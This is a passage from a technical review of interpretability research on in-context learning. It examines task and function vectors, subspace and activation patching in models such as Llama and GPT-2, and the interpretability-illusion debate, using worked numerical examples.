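Taken literally, however, the rank argument rules out tasks that the task vector can do. All outputs of a rank-one map are multiples of one vector, so it can't send "a" to "A" and "b" to "B" if the vectors for the two answers aren't parallel, and it can't copy an alphabet of independent vectors. Yet the task vector scored 91% on converting letters to upper case, probably because the language model already holds these pairs in its weights and the vector only selects the relation. The merged demonstration may therefore explain why the two directions get mixed up, but the single matrix ỹx̃ᵀ is a poor description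 of what the later layers compute.

The rank of a map is also different from the dimension of the subspace that represents the task. In the theory of Tang and colleagues, r is how many numbers it takes to distinguish one task from another. Suppose a family of tasks contains only two maps, one that leaves a vector unchanged and one that swaps its two entries. Both maps have rank two, but a single number can specify which one applies. Similarly, a model that stored "change the case" as one direction could perform the mixed task with a one-dimensional task representation. The failures in the table are evidence that the vector at the last arrow does not completely summarize the demonstrations, but they do not show that these tasks need many dimensions.

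Dong and colleagues then tried inserting several vectors. A prompt with N demonstrations has N + 1 arrows, counting the one after the query, so they made N + 1 task vectors from different sets of ten demonstrations and inserted one at each arrow. The table gives Llama-13B's average accuracy on the mixed tasks, in percent.

| Demonstrations left in the prompt | Ordinary prompting | Vector at the last arrow | Vectors at all arrows |
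|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44.8 | 60.4 | 61.8 |
| 2 | 56.5 | 62.4 | 64.5 |
| 3 | 62.2 | 66.5 | 68.1 |
| 4 | 67.2 | 70.4 | 72.5 |

Inserting vectors at all arrows scored 1.3 to 2.1 points higher than inserting one at the last arrow. The gains were consistently positive but similar in size to the variation between repeated trials. With no demonstrations in the prompt, one task vector scored 50.7%, so adding an ordinary demonstration helped far more than adding a second vector. If each vector blends the two directions in nearly the same proportions, extra vectors are close to copies of the first and add little. Alternatively, rank may not be the main obstacle. This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

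### Longer answers and composite tasks

Most of these experiments used relations between single words. In *One Task Vector is not Enough*, Tikhonov, Oseledets and Tutubalina (2026) tested 3,096 tasks derived from Alpaca, a collection of instructions with example inputs and outputs. For each test, they took a task vector from a prompt with six demonstrations and a dummy query. Many of the tasks, such as rewriting a sentence, have no single correct output, so a language model scored the answers from 0 to 10. On a sample of 50 answers, its scores agreed closely with a human annotator's.

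Task vectors again worked best at an intermediate layer, around layer 15 of 32 in Llama-3-8B and layer 24 of 36 in Qwen-3-8B. They did better than prompts without demonstrations but worse than ordinary prompting with demonstrations, and they worked well on only a small subset of the tasks. The answers scored higher for format than for correctness, which suggests that a vector often conveyed what kind of answer to give but not enough to get it right.

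Success depended on the task, and the failures tended to be tasks that require several steps, such as classifying several items or sorting a list. A vector was enough to turn "It's crucial to save water" into "Save water", or to label "World Cup football results" as sports. But when the task was to name the category of each item in "Banana, Pen, Shark", the model merely listed the items in different orders. With demonstrations in the prompt, it correctly answered that a banana is a fruit, a pen is a writing instrument and a shark is an animal.

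Tikhonov and colleagues considered two explanations: the vector might contain all the necessary information but obscure it with noise, or some of the information might be elsewhere in the model. To investigate, they built a task in which the model converts a description of a car into a structured record:

{"color":"gray","city":"Vancouver","model":"AMG GT"}

Each prompt had seven demonstrations. In one condition, the researchers inserted an ordinary task vector at the arrow before the record. In another, at each step of writing the record, they inserted a different vector taken from the matching position in the last demonstration. The table shows the average probability of the correct next token over 100 pairs of prompts and test descriptions.

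| Next token | No vector | One task vector | Vector from the matching position |
|---|---|---|---|
| "color" | 0% | 0% | 81% |
| The car's color | 2% | 2% | 61% |
| "city" | 0% | 0% | 74% |
| The car's city | 54% | 55% | 93% |
| "model" | 4% | 4% | 42% |
| The car's model | 39% | 39% | 83% |

The single task vector had almost no effect, while the matching vectors raised every probability. The matching vectors did more than copy tokens from the demonstration. In one case, the vector came from a record for a green car, but the model correctly wrote "gray" for the car in the new description. The vector must therefore have conveyed something like "give the car's color", and the model found the color in the new description.

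Noise probably doesn't explain the failure on car records, because the missing information was available at other positions. That information need not take up many dimensions, since six vectors, one for each step in the table, span at most six. The experiment shows that a model can represent the parts of a task separately and close to where it needs them, which a single insertion before the answer would miss. But this evidence comes from one artificial task, and Tikhonov and colleagues did not show that several vectors would also fix the failures among their 3,096 tasks.

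Negation is a harder test of what a vector can convey. Yanaka and Yamamoto asked models to identify both the negating word in a sentence and its scope, the part of the sentence that the word affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the scope of "not" is "call customer service often". They tested several ways of giving the scope, including copying it out, putting brackets around it and naming only its last word. On queries that the models had answered correctly with demonstrations, the vectors preserved only 0–50% of the performance on scope, far less than on finding the negating word.

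They suggest that extracting several words might be hard for a model to recognise as a task, or that the models might not have learned scope well. The number of words cannot be the whole explanation, because the vectors had little effect on GPT-J-6B even when the answer was only the last word. Some evidence supports the second explanation. With ten demonstrations, GPT-J-6B copied out the scope correctly for 56.9% of sentences, barely more than the 55.7% that a simple baseline achieved. A model that gets its correct answers from a mixture of shortcuts may have no single representation of scope for a vector to transfer.

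The insertion method could also contribute. Replacing the state at the last position removes any information about the sentence that had built up there, which probably does more harm with a full sentence than with a single word. Function vectors avoid this by leaving the old state in place, yet they did worse than task vectors on scope. Neither result shows how many dimensions scope would require.

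### Training a vector

All these failures involve vectors extracted from a model's own states. Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, instead trained vectors directly to make the model perform a task. The trained vectors were more accurate than extracted ones and worked at arbitrary layers and positions, even in prompts that contained demonstrations. Since a better single vector exists, at least part of the shortfall of extracted vectors comes from the extraction method.

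Yang and colleagues also found that the vectors act mainly through the part of each attention head that transforms the information it reads, and that a small subset of heads produces most of the effect. Although the layers are nonlinear, their combined effect on a vector is largely linear. The model rotates vectors inserted in early layers towards subspaces that raise the scores of relevant answers, and mostly rescales those inserted in later layers. A single inserted vector can therefore end up in the kind of task-aligned subspace that researchers patch directly.

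However, a trained vector shows only that some vector is sufficient, not that the demonstrations normally produce it. Training uses many examples and can find a direction that the model does not use in ordinary prompts, the same risk that Makelov, Lange and Nanda identified for subspace patches. Trained vectors are more useful for testing how much one vector can do. For example, if a trained vector could reliably change letter case in both directions, the 55% that Dong and colleagues measured would reflect a limit of their extraction method, not of single vectors in general.

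## How patching measures what a subspace leaves unexplained

Unlike a trained vector, a subspace patch copies values that the model itself computed from the demonstrations. The recovery rate can still mislead, because it depends on the subspace but also on how the experimenter corrupts the prompt and scores the output, and on which layer and position the patch changes.

### The corrupted prompt

Patching detects only what differs between the two runs, so each way of corrupting a prompt tests something different. Heimersheim and Nanda give the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from an Italian translation shows where the model stores the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" shows where it handles the landmark. For the clean prompt "France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Peru:", the options include these:

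| Corrupted prompt | What differs from the clean prompt |
|---|---|
| France: Tokyo, Japan: Paris, Peru: | Which city goes with which country |
| France: French, Japan: Japanese, Peru: | The relation and the kind of answer |
| lamp: seven, river: soon, Peru: | The relation, the kind of answer and whether there is a task at all |
| France: Paris, Japan: Tokyo, Kenya: | The query |

A direction that stores "the answer is a city" adds nothing to the recovery rate in the first row but could add a lot in the second. In the last row the demonstrations are intact, so the rate measures how the model carries information about the query, not the task. *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) separates such cases by reporting different patching results for corrupted descriptions, labels and queries, on tasks such as antonyms and capitals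 in Llama-3.1 70B.

The recovery rate also depends on the choice of corrupted prompt, because accuracy on that prompt counts as zero recovery. In the earlier illustration, clean accuracy was 80%, corrupted accuracy 30% and patched accuracy 65%, so the recovery rate was 70%. If another corruption lowered accuracy to 0% and the patch still raised it to 65%, the rate would be 65/80, or 81%. The unexplained share would fall from 30% to 19% even though patched accuracy had not changed.

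Some researchers corrupt the prompt by adding random noise to its token vectors. Heimersheim and Nanda advise against this because the result is very sensitive to the amount of noise. With slightly too little, the model can still answer correctly, so there is no lost performance for patching to restore.

### The layer and position

Patching the full state at the last position after the final layer always restores 100% of the performance, because the unembedding takes only that vector as input. The same patch restores little in the earliest layers, before attention heads have moved much information about the task to that position.

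The change between these extremes can be abrupt. In *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026) studied how the 28-layer model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct finds the largest of several numbers. With three numbers in the prompt, they patched the full state at the last position and scored the result by logits. Average recovery jumped from 9% to 55% at layer 20.

Late patches are also ambiguous. If the clean and corrupted runs have the same query, the clean state may already contain "Lima", and a patch that copies the answer gets the same score as one that copies the relation. Hindupur and colleagues could distinguish these cases because their two runs contained different numbers. In one pair, the task was to find the maximum of 99 and 61 in the clean prompt and of 12 and 61 in the corrupted prompt. When they patched a single direction at the position of the first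 number, the model output 12. The patch had therefore transferred something like "the first number is larger", not the number 99. If they had scored only the clean answer, 99, they would have counted this patch as a failure.

### Accuracy, probability and logits

Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the highest logit among the wrong answers. Suppose patching a subspace always adds 5 to the margin, patching its complement adds 3, and patching the full state adds 8, which restores the clean margin. The table shows the resulting margins for three invented queries.

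| Query | Corrupted run | Subspace patch | Complement patch | Full-state patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2 | +3 | +1 | +6 |
| B | −4 | +1 | −1 | +4 |
| C | −6 | −1 | −3 | +2 |

In every row, the subspace supplies five eighths of the change and the complement supplies three eighths. But for query A, either patch alone restores the right answer, so their recovery rates by accuracy sum to 200%. For query B, only the subspace patch restores the right answer, so the complement appears to contribute nothing. For query C, neither patch alone restores the right answer, so the rates sum to 0%, although the full-state patch has a recovery rate of 100%.

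Other scores give different values for the same patches. Suppose that for query B, only the right answer and its rival have appreciable probability. The probability of the right answer is then 1/(1 + e^(−margin)).

| Score for query B | Subspace recovery | Complement recovery | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 62.5% | 37.5% | 100% |
| Probability | 74.0% | 26.0% | 100% |
| Log-probability | 92.6% | 67.6% | 160.2% |
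| Accuracy | 100% | 0% | 100% |

Log-probability cannot exceed zero, and the right answer's log-probability is already close to zero once that answer is well ahead of the alternative. Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few units of margin, which either patch can produce. The probabilities sum to 100% only because the corrupted and clean margins, −4 and +4, are symmetric around zero.

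Tang and colleagues report that patching the complement restored 0% of the lost accuracy, but the patch could still have raised the logits of the right answers. Logits usually show partial effects better than accuracy does, and Heimersheim and Nanda describe contributions to them as roughly additive.

The choice of score affects real experiments too. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL to find where the model recalls facts. The effect was concentrated at the last token of the subject's name when scored by probability, with a ratio of 4.33, but the ratio was only 1.22 when scored by logit difference. The ratios were 1.74 and 0.77, respectively, when random noise was used to corrupt the prompt.

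Even effects measured in logits may not add up, because later layers can respond to combinations of signals. Hindupur and colleagues found that copying one attention head's output into an otherwise corrupted state had almost no effect. To see what each head contributed, they also had to restore part or all of the residual vector at the same position. Removing a component can also make it look less important than it is, because other components may compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backup components replaced about 70% of the lost contribution to the logits.

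### Locating the unexplained share

A subspace patch alone shows only how much performance is missing. Two more patches at the same layer and position help locate the missing part. The table extends the earlier illustration, in which clean accuracy is 80% and corrupted accuracy is 30%.

| Patch | Accuracy | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Subspace only | 65% | 70% |
| Full state | 75% | 90% |
| Complement only | 35% | 10% |

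The full-state patch recovers 20 percentage points more than the subspace patch. Both patches change the same vector, so this difference comes from directions outside the subspace. The full-state patch still falls 10 points short of 100%, and that shortfall must depend on something outside the patched state, such as the corrupted vectors at other positions. These two gaps add up to the 30% that the subspace leaves unexplained.

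The complement-only patch tests whether the rest of the state can help without the subspace. Here it recovers 10%, half of what the complement adds when the subspace is already clean. The other half might require both parts to work together, or the complement might move some margins in the right direction without making them positive. Scoring the same patches by logits would help separate these possibilities. If the complement had instead recovered 60% on its own, the two partial patches would sum to more than the full-state patch, which would suggest that the subspace and its complement carry some of the same information.

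The difference between the full-state and subspace patches can be negative. Hindupur and colleagues warn that patching only a few dimensions can outperform patching the full state, so they treat the full-state patch as a reference, not an upper limit. This could happen if the complement also carries signals that favour other answers. A difference of zero can mean that the complement does nothing or that its helpful and harmful effects cancel out.

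### How a patch can create a new path

A subspace can also have a high recovery rate when the model doesn't use it. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion. The illusion requires one direction along which activations differ between the two runs but don't affect the output, and another along which activations could affect the output but are normally constant.

Suppose a state has two coordinates. The clean state is (1, 0), the corrupted state is (−1, 0), and the output depends only on the second coordinate. The output is the same in both runs, so this state does not explain any difference between them. Now patch along the direction (1, 1). The two states differ by (2, 0), whose projection onto that direction is (1, 1), so the patched state is

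(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The patch changes the second coordinate from 0 to 1, a value it had in neither run, and so turns a difference that doesn't affect the output into one that does.

Patching a subspace can restore a network's output without changing the value that normally carries the signal. Makelov and colleagues describe a network that turns an input x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs the third value plus twice the second. The second value is normally 0, so the output is x and the information travels through the third value. Suppose the clean input is 5 and the corrupted input is 1. Patching the corrupted run along (1, 1, 0) changes its hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch recovers 100% of the clean output, although the third value is still 1.

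In the two-coordinate example, a full-state patch reveals the problem but a complement patch does not. The complement of (1, 1) is (1, −1), and patching along it gives (0, −1), which moves the output the wrong way. If a positive output meant a correct answer, patching the subspace would recover all of the accuracy and patching the complement none, as they would if the subspace really carried the signal. The full-state patch gives (1, 0), which leaves the output unchanged.

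### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-2 Small, which can supply the missing name in a sentence such as "Mary and John met at the café, and John handed a book to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had shown that a few attention heads signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and that later heads use this signal to copy the other name. MLP layer 8 lies between these two groups of heads but appeared to contribute little.

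They used distributed alignment search to look for a direction that carried the position signal. This method trains a subspace so that patching it changes the answer in a chosen way. The patches came from sentences with the names in the opposite order, so a successful patch gave "John" the higher logit. The main score was the percentage by which the patch reduced the logit difference between the two names. At 100% the two logits are equal on average, and above 100% the wrong name's logit is higher on average. The table also shows how often the patch made the wrong name the model's top answer.

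| What the patch copies | MLP layer 8: logit score | MLP layer 8: answers flipped | Residual stream: logit score | Residual stream: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full state | −8% | 0.0% | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Part that later computation reads | 13.5% | 0.2% | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Part that it ignores | 0% | 0.0% | 13.9% | 0.4% |

In the MLP layer, copying one direction closed almost half the gap, while copying the whole hidden state slightly widened it. That state has 3,072 dimensions, and the layer's output matrix maps at least 2,304 of them to zero. When Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the learned direction that the matrix maps to zero, most of the effect disappeared. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random ones, so the effect depended more on the layer's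 position than on its learned weights.

The direction in the residual stream after layer 8 passed the same test. Every direction there can affect at least one later layer, so Makelov and colleagues approximated the part that matters with the 192 dimensions read by the queries of three important name-copying heads. Removing the part of the direction outside those dimensions barely changed the result. They also checked that the heads known to produce the position signal write to this direction.

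The illusion can also occur with many directions. A learned 100-dimensional subspace in the MLP layer scored 62%, but the score fell to 17% when Makelov and colleagues split each of its directions into the part that the output matrix reads and the part that it ignores, and patched all these parts as separate directions. In the residual stream, the scores before and after the split were 190% and 200%.

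Makelov and colleagues trained directions in the MLP layers of GPT-2 XL to change the facts it recalled, such as making it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Patching along these directions often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they patched only the part of the direction that the output matrix does not map to zero. Copying the full MLP state also had a negligible effect. They showed that editing a fact in the model's weights can work similarly, which could explain why such edits succeed even in layers that do not seem to store the fact.

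They recommend searching in the residual stream because every update to a position passes through it. The main experiments on in-context learning do this, which makes the illusion less likely. It doesn't rule the illusion out, because the few later heads that matter for a task could still be unaffected by a direction that other heads read.

### The objection to calling it an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed distributed alignment search, reject the term "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that the supposed illusions reflect how networks spread information across many units. Inputs naturally make activations vary in directions that later layers ignore, so even a good explanation may include some of those directions.

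Wu and colleagues demonstrate this with the three-value network. The right direction is (0, 0, 1) because the third value carries the signal. But the output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the direction splits into a part that doesn't affect the output, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a part that does, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1 using only the part that affects the output, the output is 1.8 instead of 5. Only 20% of the effect remains, so the right direction would be classified as an illusion under this test.

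This calculation depends on the length of the readable part, which is less than 1, but the formula for a subspace patch requires a unit vector. When the readable part is scaled to unit length, the patch restores the full output of 5. The output depends only on the component along (0, 2, 1), so copying that component copies the output. This contradicts Wu and colleagues' statement that rescaling would make the loss larger. The misleading direction (1, 1, 0) has a readable part along the same line, so it would also pass the test. The test therefore can't distinguish a good direction from a bad one in a network with a single output number. It is more informative in GPT-2 Small, where the MLP output has 768 dimensions.

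Wu and colleagues' objections to the GPT-2 evidence are stronger. Patching the direction in the MLP layer flipped only 4.2% of answers, while GPT-2 Small gets about 91.6% right without a patch. They interpret this as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a fractional logit score can be high when almost nothing has changed. For example, if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the score is about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had defended the score by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer, so one that moves the logits halfway is important even if it can't change the answer alone. Reporting logits and accuracy together would address both concerns.

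Wu and colleagues also criticise the factual-recall experiment because each direction was trained and tested on the same single pair of facts. Such a direction may only return the answer from the source prompt, and probably would not work for other facts.

Both groups concluded that the MLP layer carries almost no position information. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, their direction in the residual stream flipped about 70% of answers, compared with 4% for the MLP layer. The groups disagree about whether a path that opens only under patching reveals hidden structure in the model or is an artefact of the method. Either way, recovery through such a path does not show how much of the normal computation the subspace explains.

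### Choosing the subspace

A poor choice of subspace can also make the unexplained share look too large. One common method ranks directions by how much the internal states vary along them, then keeps enough to account for a chosen percentage of the variance. Tang and colleagues used a threshold of 98% and got subspaces of 68 to 73 dimensions in a 4,096-dimensional residual stream.

The directions a subspace leaves out can hold little of the variance and still have a large effect on the margin. Suppose the states vary with a standard deviation of 10 along one direction and 1 along another. The variances are 100 and 1, so the first direction holds 99% of the total. If moving one unit along the first direction changes the margin by 0.1 and moving one unit along the second changes it by 1, then a change of one standard deviation along either direction changes the margin by 1. A subspace chosen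 to hold 98% of the variance would include only the first direction and miss half of the effect.

Distributed alignment search avoids this by choosing directions for their effect on the output, but it may find the wrong variable. Hindupur and colleagues trained a direction at the position of the second number, meant to represent that number, but it partly represented the result of the comparison. They used the direction of greatest variance there instead. The same problem could arise with in-context learning if a subspace meant to represent the task also contains the answer.

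Researchers compare the chosen subspace with others of the same dimension to check that its effect is specific. Random subspaces are a weak control. On average, a random k-dimensional subspace captures k/d of the squared length of a d-dimensional vector. With 70 dimensions out of 4,096, that is 1.7%, so a patch along random directions hardly changes the state. A subspace from an unrelated task is a stronger control because the model's states do vary along its directions. Tang and colleagues used both controls and found that they largely failed to restore performance.

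Hindupur and colleagues also tested each direction on three-number prompts where the number it was supposed to carry did not change, so patching it should have had no effect. None of these controls rules out the illusion. Random directions or directions from another task would rarely combine an ignored direction with a dormant one in the way the illusion requires, so patching them could fail even when the chosen subspace works through an artificial path.

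A trained subspace can also overfit, because a direction in Qwen's residual stream has 3,584 entries, far more than a small training set has examples. When Hindupur and colleagues fitted a subspace to 16 examples, patching it produced the intended answer on all of them, a score of 1.000, but it scored only 0.688 on new examples. They therefore used 128 examples. They also trained one direction again from a different starting point. For two-digit numbers, the two versions were almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of 0.99, and both scored 0.94 on new examples. For three-digit numbers, the similarity was 0.82 and the scores were 0.86 and 0.80.

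Makelov and colleagues also found overfitting when they trained on sentences with only two names, but those directions had little effect in layers that did not carry the position signal. Their main experiments tested directions on new names, objects, places and sentence templates. Measuring the unexplained share only on the training examples makes it look too small, while measuring it on new examples may make it look too large, because a subspace fitted to more examples might have recovered more.

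## Patching a subspace in factual and translation tasks

Tang and colleagues patched subspaces in Llama-3-8B and recovered 78.8% of the lost performance on factual questions but only 40.5% on translating single words. They made both patches near the end of the model, where the internal state may already contain the answer, so it is unclear whether the subspaces carry the task at all.

### Building the subspace

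The factual questions came from CounterFact, a dataset of simple facts such as the capital of a country. Tang and colleagues kept 34 relations and tested 90 held-out queries for each. Every clean prompt had 12 demonstrations of one relation. The corrupted prompts had the same format and length, but their demonstrations did not follow a consistent relation, for example because the answers were shuffled.

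To choose a layer, they copied the full state at the last position from the clean run into the corrupted run at each of Llama-3-8B's 32 layers, numbered from 0. Patching restored almost nothing up to layer 14 and a little at layers 15 to 20. Recovery rose steeply after layer 21. They chose layer 30, the second-to-last, for their main experiments.

They then looked for directions in the state at that layer that vary with the answer. Let hᵢ be the state at the last position for prompt i, and let yᵢ be the row of the unembedding for the first token of the correct answer. They averaged the products of the two over n clean prompts:

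C = (1/n) Σ hᵢyᵢᵀ

This cross-covariance matrix measures how directions of the state vary together with directions of the answer vectors. Its singular value decomposition gives pairs of these directions, each with a strength. Tang and colleagues added pairs, strongest first, until their squared strengths made up 98% of the total, and used the state directions from those pairs as the subspace.

In the main patching test, the subspace had 73 dimensions, or 1.8% of the 4,096 in the residual stream. The number stayed between 68 and 74 for prompts with 2 to 12 demonstrations. It fell from 69 to about 61 as the estimation sample grew, probably because small samples leave more noise in the weakest directions. The number also depends on the estimator and on the 98% threshold, so Tang and colleagues do not claim that there is one true dimension.

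### Recovery on factual questions

The table shows accuracy in percent, with recovery rates in brackets. It includes the translation task and Qwen2.5-7B, which Tang and colleagues patched at the 27th of its 28 layers.

| | Facts, Llama-3-8B | Facts, Qwen2.5-7B | Translation, Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace dimensions | 73 of 4,096 | 45 of 3,584 | 92 of 4,096 |
| No patch | 40.0 | 32.5 | about 0 |
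| Clean run | 66.0 | 57.0 | 73.0 |
| Full-state patch | 65.5 (98.1%) | 57.0 (100.0%) | 52.6 (72.0%) |
| Subspace patch | 60.5 (78.8%) | 53.0 (83.7%) | 29.6 (40.5%) |
| Complement patch | 40.0 (0.0%) | 21.0 (−46.9%) | 0.7 (1.0%) |

On factual questions, Llama-3-8B's accuracy with the subspace patch was 5.5 percentage points below the clean run. Patching the full state recovered 5.0 of those points, so nearly all of the shortfall came from directions outside the subspace at the same position and layer. But patching those directions alone left accuracy at 40.0%, though it may still have raised the logits of the right answers.

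In Qwen2.5-7B, patching in the clean complement while leaving the subspace corrupted lowered accuracy by 11.5 points, whereas patching in both clean parts restored all of the accuracy lost to corruption. Tang and colleagues treat the complement patch as a control, because it shows that copying thousands of dimensions does not by itself restore performance. But the drop in accuracy also shows that the complement can affect the output.

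Tang and colleagues also tested whether the subspace could redirect a model already performing a different task. They used entities that appear in two relations. For instance, a prompt might ask for Peru's capital while the inserted state came from a prompt asking for its official language. They counted a swap as successful if the model's answer followed the inserted relation.

Replacing the full state in Llama-3-8B succeeded for 76.0% of queries in one direction and 64.0% in the other. Ordinary prompts for the two inserted relations scored 75.0% and 64.0%, so the swap worked about as well as a new set of demonstrations. In Qwen2.5-7B, full replacement succeeded for 69.0% and 61.0% of queries. Replacing just the 45-dimensional subspace succeeded for 59.0% and 56.0%, and replacing just its complement succeeded for 8.0% and 5.0%.

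Another experiment in Llama-3-8B compared subspaces of equal dimension. Patching the learned subspace made the model give the inserted relation's answer for 58.8% of queries, compared with 2.3% for a random subspace, 3.3% for a subspace from an unrelated task, and 2.5% with no intervention. The effect therefore depends on which directions the patch copies, not just how many.

### The gap in translation

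The translation task used English words with their French and Spanish equivalents. Prompts contained pairs such as "water → eau" but never named the target language, so the model had to infer it from the demonstrations. Tang and colleagues kept only words whose French and Spanish translations were both single tokens and did not overlap.

Here, the "corrupted" run had nothing wrong with it. Its demonstrations consistently showed Spanish, but Tang and colleagues scored its answers against the French translations, which is why unpatched accuracy was close to zero. They then patched in the state from a French prompt with the same query. The three measurements divide the clean run's accuracy of 73.0% as follows:

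| Part of the clean accuracy | Percentage points | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Restored by the subspace patch | 29.6 | 40.5% |
| Added by patching the rest of the state | 23.0 | 31.5% |
| Not restored by the full-state patch | 20.4 | 28.0% |

The subspace leaves 59.5% of the gap unexplained. Slightly more than half of this comes from the part of the patched state outside the subspace, and the rest depends on something outside that state.

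The complement contributes 31.5% when the subspace is also clean but only 1.0% alone. This would happen if the subspace mainly selected the language and the complement helped to select the word. If only the complement were clean, the state would still favour Spanish, and the model would keep answering "agua". If only the subspace were clean, the state would favour French but might lack some of what the model needs to choose "eau". The accuracies alone can't rule out another explanation, that both parts raised the logit of "eau" and most queries needed both increases.

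The 28.0% outside the patched state is surprisingly large for a patch so near the output. At most two layers remain, but their attention heads can still attend to the Spanish demonstrations at earlier positions. The equivalent figure for factual questions was 1.9%, perhaps because shuffled answers don't consistently favour any one alternative, while the Spanish demonstrations support a specific wrong word.

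However, the swap results for translation conflict with this breakdown. Replacing the full state changed the output language for 72.0% of queries in each direction, close to the accuracy of ordinary French and Spanish prompts (73.0% and 72.0%). Replacing only the subspace worked for 66.7% of queries from French to Spanish and 65.3% from Spanish to French, while replacing only the complement worked for 0.0% in both directions.

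The swap from Spanish to French appears to be the same operation as the patch, since both insert a state from a French prompt into a Spanish one at layer 30. Yet the subspace scored 65.3% in the swap and 29.6% in the patching test, and the full state scored 72.0% and 52.6%. Tang and colleagues do not explain the difference. They may have used different queries or a looser criterion for the swaps, such as accepting any French word, but a looser criterion would probably have raised the full-state score well above the accuracy of ordinary prompts.

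If the swaps did require the right word, the subspace would fall only 7.7 points short of the 73.0% that ordinary French prompts achieve, leaving about 11% of the gap unexplained instead of 59.5%. Almost none of that shortfall would lie outside the patched state. The translation experiments consistently show that the complement does very little alone, but they do not establish how much the subspace leaves out.

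### Does the subspace carry the task or the answer?

The way Tang and colleagues built the subspace raises a more basic doubt. We can rewrite the cross-covariance matrix by grouping prompts with the same answer token:

C = Σₐ (nₐ/n) h̄ₐyₐᵀ

Here nₐ is the number of prompts with answer a, and h̄ₐ is the model's average state on those prompts. Every direction in the subspace is therefore a combination of these averages. Because the formula does not include the relation, prompts with the answer "French" contribute to the same average whether they ask about a country's official language or a writer's native language.

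The number of dimensions also suggests that the subspace contains more than task information. The average states for 34 relations can span at most 34 dimensions, but the factual subspace had 73. In translation, one direction is enough to distinguish the average French state from the average Spanish one, but the subspace had 92 dimensions. The extra directions must reflect other differences, and the method favours differences between answers.

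The subspace can still contain information about the task. Answers to the same relation tend to resemble one another, so directions that separate cities from languages also help separate the relations. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that information about the task and the answer can share a subspace built from the unembeddings of the possible labels. Some attention heads move the state towards this subspace, which favours the possible labels in general, while others rotate the state within it towards the correct label.

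The patching tests can't show whether the subspace carries the relation or just the answer, because the clean and corrupted runs use the same question and a patch at layer 30 may copy the answer. The swaps have the same limitation, since a state from a prompt about Peru's official language may contain "Spanish", and inserting it would make the model appear to follow the new relation. The subspace from an unrelated task is also a weak control, because it is derived from other answers and may not capture the ones the patch needs to transfer.

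Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, avoided this problem by changing the query as well as the languages. In Llama 2 7B, one prompt asked for the Italian translation of a German word, such as the word for "book", and the other for the Chinese translation of a French word, such as the word for "lemon". They copied the full state at the last position from the Italian prompt into the Chinese one, at one layer at a time:

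| Layer of the patch | Typical answer | What the patch transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0–11 | Chinese for "lemon" | Neither the language nor the word |
| 12–16 | "limone", Italian for "lemon" | The output language |
| About 16–31 | "libro", Italian for "book" | The output language and the word |

A late patch thus transferred the answer from its source prompt, and the model stopped translating the query in its own prompt. Dumas and colleagues repeated the experiment in Llama 3 8B and several other models. These models gave the equivalent of "limone" less often, which suggests that they compute the language and the word at overlapping layers.

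Layer 30 is well within the range where the Llama 2 patch transferred the word, so a full-state patch there in Llama-3-8B probably transfers much of the answer along with the language. The 92-dimensional subspace could still isolate the language, but Tang and colleagues chose its directions to match answer words, not to separate French from Spanish.

If the subspace mainly carries answers, that could also help explain why it recovered less in the translation patching test. Many factual questions have the same languages and countries as answers, so a few dozen average states can cover many of them. In translation, almost every word has a different answer, and 92 directions may not cover words outside the estimation sample. But the high success rate of the swaps counts against this explanation, unless they were judged by a looser criterion.

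Vectors extracted from other queries provide further evidence. Yang and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, task vectors and function vectors lost much of their accuracy when inserted beyond a certain depth, as we would expect if late states contain the answer to their own query. But vectors they trained for late layers still had some effect, so the last layers can respond to a general task signal, even though one extracted from another prompt seems to help little there.

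Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared the layers where function vectors work with the layers where the answer becomes readable. He tested 12 tasks in six models with 7 to 9 billion weights, including Llama-3.1-8B. Each vector was the model's average state with demonstrations minus its average state without them. He looked for the answer with the logit lens, which applies the model's unembedding to states from earlier layers.

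Function vectors worked best at layers 2 to 8, while the correct answer became readable only around layers 28 to 32. When Nadaf applied the unembedding to the vectors, even those with over 90% accuracy produced incoherent lists of words. A vector can therefore make a model perform a task without pointing towards the task's answers, so a subspace built from answer vectors could miss it.

The logit lens can also miss information that is present in a different form. In ten cases, a vector worked even though the lens did not decode the answer at any layer. A small nonlinear probe decoded the answer in five of these cases. The other five, along with the incoherent word lists, still suggest that directions for a task need not resemble directions for its answers.

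One could test directly whether the subspace carries the relation or the answer by taking the clean state from a different query, for example by patching the subspace from a prompt about Turkey into a question about Peru. The model would answer "Lima" if the subspace carried the relation and "Ankara" if it carried the answer.

### Tests of format, noise and depth

Tang and colleagues offer several results to support the view that the subspace represents the task. They wrote prompts for five relations in three formats: symbolic, question and answer, and verbose natural language. For each prompt, they subtracted the state without demonstrations from the state with them. They then used the silhouette score to measure how well the differences clustered by relation and by format. The score runs from −1 to 1 and is high when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group.

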